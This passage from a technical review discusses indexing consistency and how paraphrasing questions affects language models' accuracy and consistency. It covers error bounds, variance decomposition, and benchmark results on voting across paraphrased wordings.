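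The opposing view is that consistency and successful retrieval go together. Ellis, Furner-Hines and Willett (1994), in *Measuring the consistency of assignment of hypertext links in full-text documents*, note that studies of document retrieval had suggested a positive association. Bailey and colleagues found that results tended to be better for search topics where they were more consistent, although an easy topic could make results both better and more consistent.

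Inconsistent labels can also make retrieval worse even when every label is correct. Suppose an index has ten papers on one subject, five under "keyphrase generation" and five under "keyphrase prediction". Both labels are right, but a search for either finds only half the papers. If all ten were under one label, a search for that label would find all ten.

Soergel, in *Indexing and retrieval performance*, treats correctness and consistency as separate characteristics of indexing. Golub and colleagues cite Soergel for the view that high consistency is necessary for high correctness but not sufficient. System A shows why it is not sufficient. Consistency is necessary if a correct list must contain all ten right phrases and nothing else, because any two correct lists are then identical. System B seems to show that consistency is unnecessary, but only if correctness ignores omissions.

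### How much error a disagreement implies

If a question has only one right answer and a model answers two versions of it differently, at least one of those answers is wrong. So if the answers differ for a share d of pairs, the average error rate over both versions is at least d/2.

In the earlier *Seinfeld* example, the model answered NBC three times and ABC once. Half of the pairs disagree (d = 0.5), so the error rate must be at least 25 percent. It is exactly 25 percent because NBC is the right answer. If the model had answered ABC three times and NBC once, d would still be 0.5, but the error rate would be 75 percent.

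The bound is a minimum error rate, so frequent disagreement rules out high accuracy. The real error rate can be much higher than the bound, even when a model's answers rarely change. In the study of clinical questions by Alkaeed and colleagues, 7 to 17 percent of variants changed the answer, which implies an average error rate of at least 3.5 to 8.5 percent.

A similar bound applies to lists. The Jaccard distance between two lists is 1 minus Hooper's measure. It obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one list to another by way of a third can't be shorter than going directly. If A and B are a system's lists for the two versions and R is the reference set for both, then:

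distance(A, B) ≤ distance(A, R) + distance(R, B).

One2Set scored 0.296 for consistency on the rewritten abstracts, so the average distance between its lists was 0.704. The lists' average distance from any common reference set must be at least half of that, or 0.352, so their average agreement with the reference is at most 0.648. In general, a model with consistency C can have an average agreement of at most (1 + C)/2. The same bound applies to single answers, which are lists of one item.

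System B reaches this maximum. Its consistency is 0, and each of its lists has a Hooper score of 0.50 against the ten right phrases. The lists fall short only because they omit right phrases, so low consistency does not limit precision.

For keyphrases, other limits usually matter more than inconsistency. On Hooper's measure, a list of five phrases can't score above 0.50 against a reference set of ten. TGRF's consistency of 0.576 caps its average agreement at 0.788 on the same measure, which converts to an F1 score of about 0.88. The published F1 score for its design is only about 0.30 for present keyphrases on the same collection, so the system could be far more accurate without becoming more consistent.

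The bound for lists also requires that both versions have the same reference set, so it doesn't apply if a rewrite removes a topic.

### Errors that another wording would fix

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Srikanth and colleagues derive roughly the kind of equation Cooper asked for. Their measure of consistency, C, counts two wrong answers as agreement.

1. Let θ be the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right. The probability that it is right on both paraphrases is θ², and the probability that it is wrong on both is (1 − θ)². These add up to 1 − 2θ(1 − θ), the model's consistency on that problem.
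2. If the model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, θ(1 − θ) is the variance of its score on that problem. Let V be the average of this variance over all problems. Then C = 1 − 2V, so V = (1 − C)/2.
3. If the model's overall accuracy is A, the total variance of its scores is A(1 − A). The rest of this variance comes from some problems being harder than others.
4. The share of the variance due to wording is therefore (1 − C) / (2A(1 − A)).

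The table applies the formula to two models with the same consistency, C = 0.9. The last column gives the probability that a model gets one paraphrase of a problem right given that it gets another wrong, which is (1 − C) / (2(1 − A)).

| Accuracy | Variance due to wording | Total variance | Share due to wording | Chance that another wording fixes an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 56% | 50% |
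| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 21% | 12.5% |

Two models can both have a consistency of 0.9 but differ in how many of their errors rewording would fix. If a model's accuracy is 0.9, rewording the problem would fix half of its errors. If its accuracy is 0.6, most of its errors would remain. The lowest possible consistency also depends on accuracy. It is 0.82 for the first model and 0.52 for the second.

To measure C, Srikanth and colleagues built ParaNLU, a set of 1,000 reasoning problems with 7,782 paraphrases. Crowd workers wrote the paraphrases, and one of the researchers checked them all. Three quarters of the problems involve a hypothesis and new information, as above. In the rest, the task is to choose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations, for example that George decided to buy a television and that it turned out just as he had hoped.

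The models ranged from simple word-count models to a version of GPT-3. RoBERTa was the most accurate and had a consistency of around 0.9. None of the models had both high accuracy and high consistency.

The researchers also checked whether the inconsistency came from accidental clues in the problems. Crowd workers sometimes use words that give away the answer, and a model that relies on those words may fail when a paraphrase removes them. To find such problems, the researchers trained a second model on the new information alone, without the hypothesis, and treated the problems it still got right as likely to contain clues.

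RoBERTa was inconsistent on both kinds of problem. In one of the three datasets, its consistency was 0.91 on problems with likely clues and 0.84 on the others. By the formula, wording accounts for 35 to 37 percent of the variance on problems with likely clues across the three datasets, and 39 to 49 percent on the others. Accidental clues therefore don't explain most of RoBERTa's sensitivity to wording.

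In three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on paraphrases written by language models than on those written by people, who changed the wording more. Studies that use only machine paraphrases may therefore underestimate how much a model's errors depend on phrasing. Some of the difference may come from ParaNLU's rules, which let people add small details that a strict paraphrase would leave out.

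### Stable averages and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing questions changed models' answers but left accuracy stable, as Hua and colleagues found with prompt templates. Their 13 models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, LLaMA-3 8B, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. None is newer than 2025, so the size of the effects may differ for current models.

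Average accuracy over the paraphrases was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and always within 7.3 points. The next table gives the results for GPT-4.1.

| Benchmark | Right on the original wording | Average over all wordings | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
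| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% |

GPT-4.1 answered every wording correctly for 70 percent of the GSM8K problems. Each problem had about nine wordings, so if errors had been equally likely on every wording, that figure would have been only about 36 percent. The errors were therefore concentrated on certain problems, although the model also answered some wordings of many of those problems correctly.

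Faghih and colleagues report that up to 47 percent of paraphrase sets received conflicting labels. The actual maximum may be higher, because some of their figures contradict each other. They give a conflict rate of 15 percent for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. But the model got 94 percent of the problems right in their original wording and only 70 percent right in every wording, so at least 24 percent had conflicting labels. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the model with the highest conflict rate, a separate table implies a rate of about 65 percent on the same benchmark.

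Accuracy stays stable because gains and losses mostly cancel out. Replacing Qwen-3 0.6B's answer to each original MATH-500 problem with its most common result across wordings changed about 14 percent of the problems from right to wrong and 9 percent from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by less than 5 points, even though 23 percent of the results changed.

A label can change without a right answer being gained or lost. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy by either method, although 23 percent of its labels differed. Only about half of those changes were between right and not right. In the rest, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

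When someone asks a question once, in a typical wording, the chance of a right answer depends on the model's average accuracy, not its consistency. Consistency affects what they can learn by asking again. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and both are right 80 percent of the time. The first is right on every wording of 80 percent of the questions and wrong on every wording of the rest. The second is right on 80 percent of the wordings of each question. Asking again in different words can reveal the second model's errors, but not the first's.

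The first model's answers always agree, so asking it twice does not help detect its errors. The second model's errors are easier to detect because it is inconsistent. When it is asked a question in two independently chosen wordings, both answers are right 64 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time, so answers that agree are right 94 percent of the time (0.64/0.68).

### Accuracy and consistency across models

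More accurate models aren't always more consistent. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency for smaller models, and 0.79 for larger ones. The paper suggests that smaller models often repeat the same wrong answer however the question is worded, while larger ones are better at keeping the right answer.

Part of the positive correlation among large models follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 95 percent of the time must be right on both wordings in at least 90 percent of pairs, so it can't be very inconsistent. At 40 percent accuracy there is no such minimum, so a model could be consistent or inconsistent.

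Faghih and colleagues found that larger Qwen-3 models were generally more accurate and more consistent, and that letting the models reason at length before answering improved both accuracy and consistency. The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, was an exception on SimpleQA, where reasoning made it less consistent. The share of questions on which its label differed from its most common label rose from 9 to 28 percent. With reasoning, it declined 38 percent of the questions instead of 90 percent, and got 0.7 percent right instead of none.

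GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini are another case where the more accurate model was less consistent. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 was right on 38 percent of the questions, and its label differed on 14 percent. GPT-4.1-mini was right on 16 percent, but its label differed on only 7 percent because it was usually wrong. Its answers may have changed more often than its labels, since two different wrong answers get the same label.

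### Combining answers across paraphrases

If a model gets a question right in some wordings and wrong in others, taking its most common answer might remove some errors, as long as the model is usually right. If each wording has an independent 80 percent chance of a right answer, the majority answer across three wordings is right about 90 percent of the time. If the chance is only 30 percent, the majority is right about 22 percent of the time, so voting lowers accuracy.

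Faghih and colleagues' results follow this pattern. On GSM8K, where every model was right on more than half of the wordings, voting beat the average wording for all 13 models, by 2 to 5 percentage points. On SimpleQA, where every model was usually wrong or declined to answer, only GPT-4.1 gained from voting.

However, across 13 models and four benchmarks, voting beat the original wording in only 8 of 52 cases and did worse in 39. The benchmark questions may be clearer than their paraphrases, or the models may have seen the originals during training. Someone who already has a well-worded question may therefore gain little from voting.

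The researchers also had a model write several paraphrases of a question and then give one answer with all of them in view. They reasoned that a model that gets at least one wording right probably has the knowledge it needs. For some models, counting a question as correct when at least one wording got the right answer would raise accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points. Some of those right answers could be guesses. A model with a 20 percent chance of guessing right on each of nine wordings would get at least one right 87 percent of the time.

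On a subset of SimpleQA, writing paraphrases before answering raised the share of correct answers for six of the seven models tested. The last column, calculated from the other results, gives the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% to 41.8% | 50.0% to 50.2% | 44% to 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% to 18.4% | 25.5% to 18.9% | 45% to 49% |
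| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% to 12.3% | 39.5% to 68.2% | 19% to 15% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0% to 5.8% | 39.2% to 54.0% | 9% to 10% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% to 4.0% | 48.3% to 76.3% | 5% to 5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0% to 2.0% | 3.7% to 10.8% | 21% to 16% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% to 1.1% | 2.4% to 21.8% | 17% to 5% |

Most of the gains came with many more wrong answers, because the models declined fewer questions. For example, Qwen-3 8B's right answers rose by 1.3 points and its wrong answers by 28 points. A prompt that told the models to guess more often might have had a similar effect, but the researchers did not test one.

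GPT-4.1 is the clearest success. Its share of right answers rose by 2.4 points, and its share of wrong answers barely rose. GPT-4o gave fewer right answers, but it declined more questions and was right more often when it answered.
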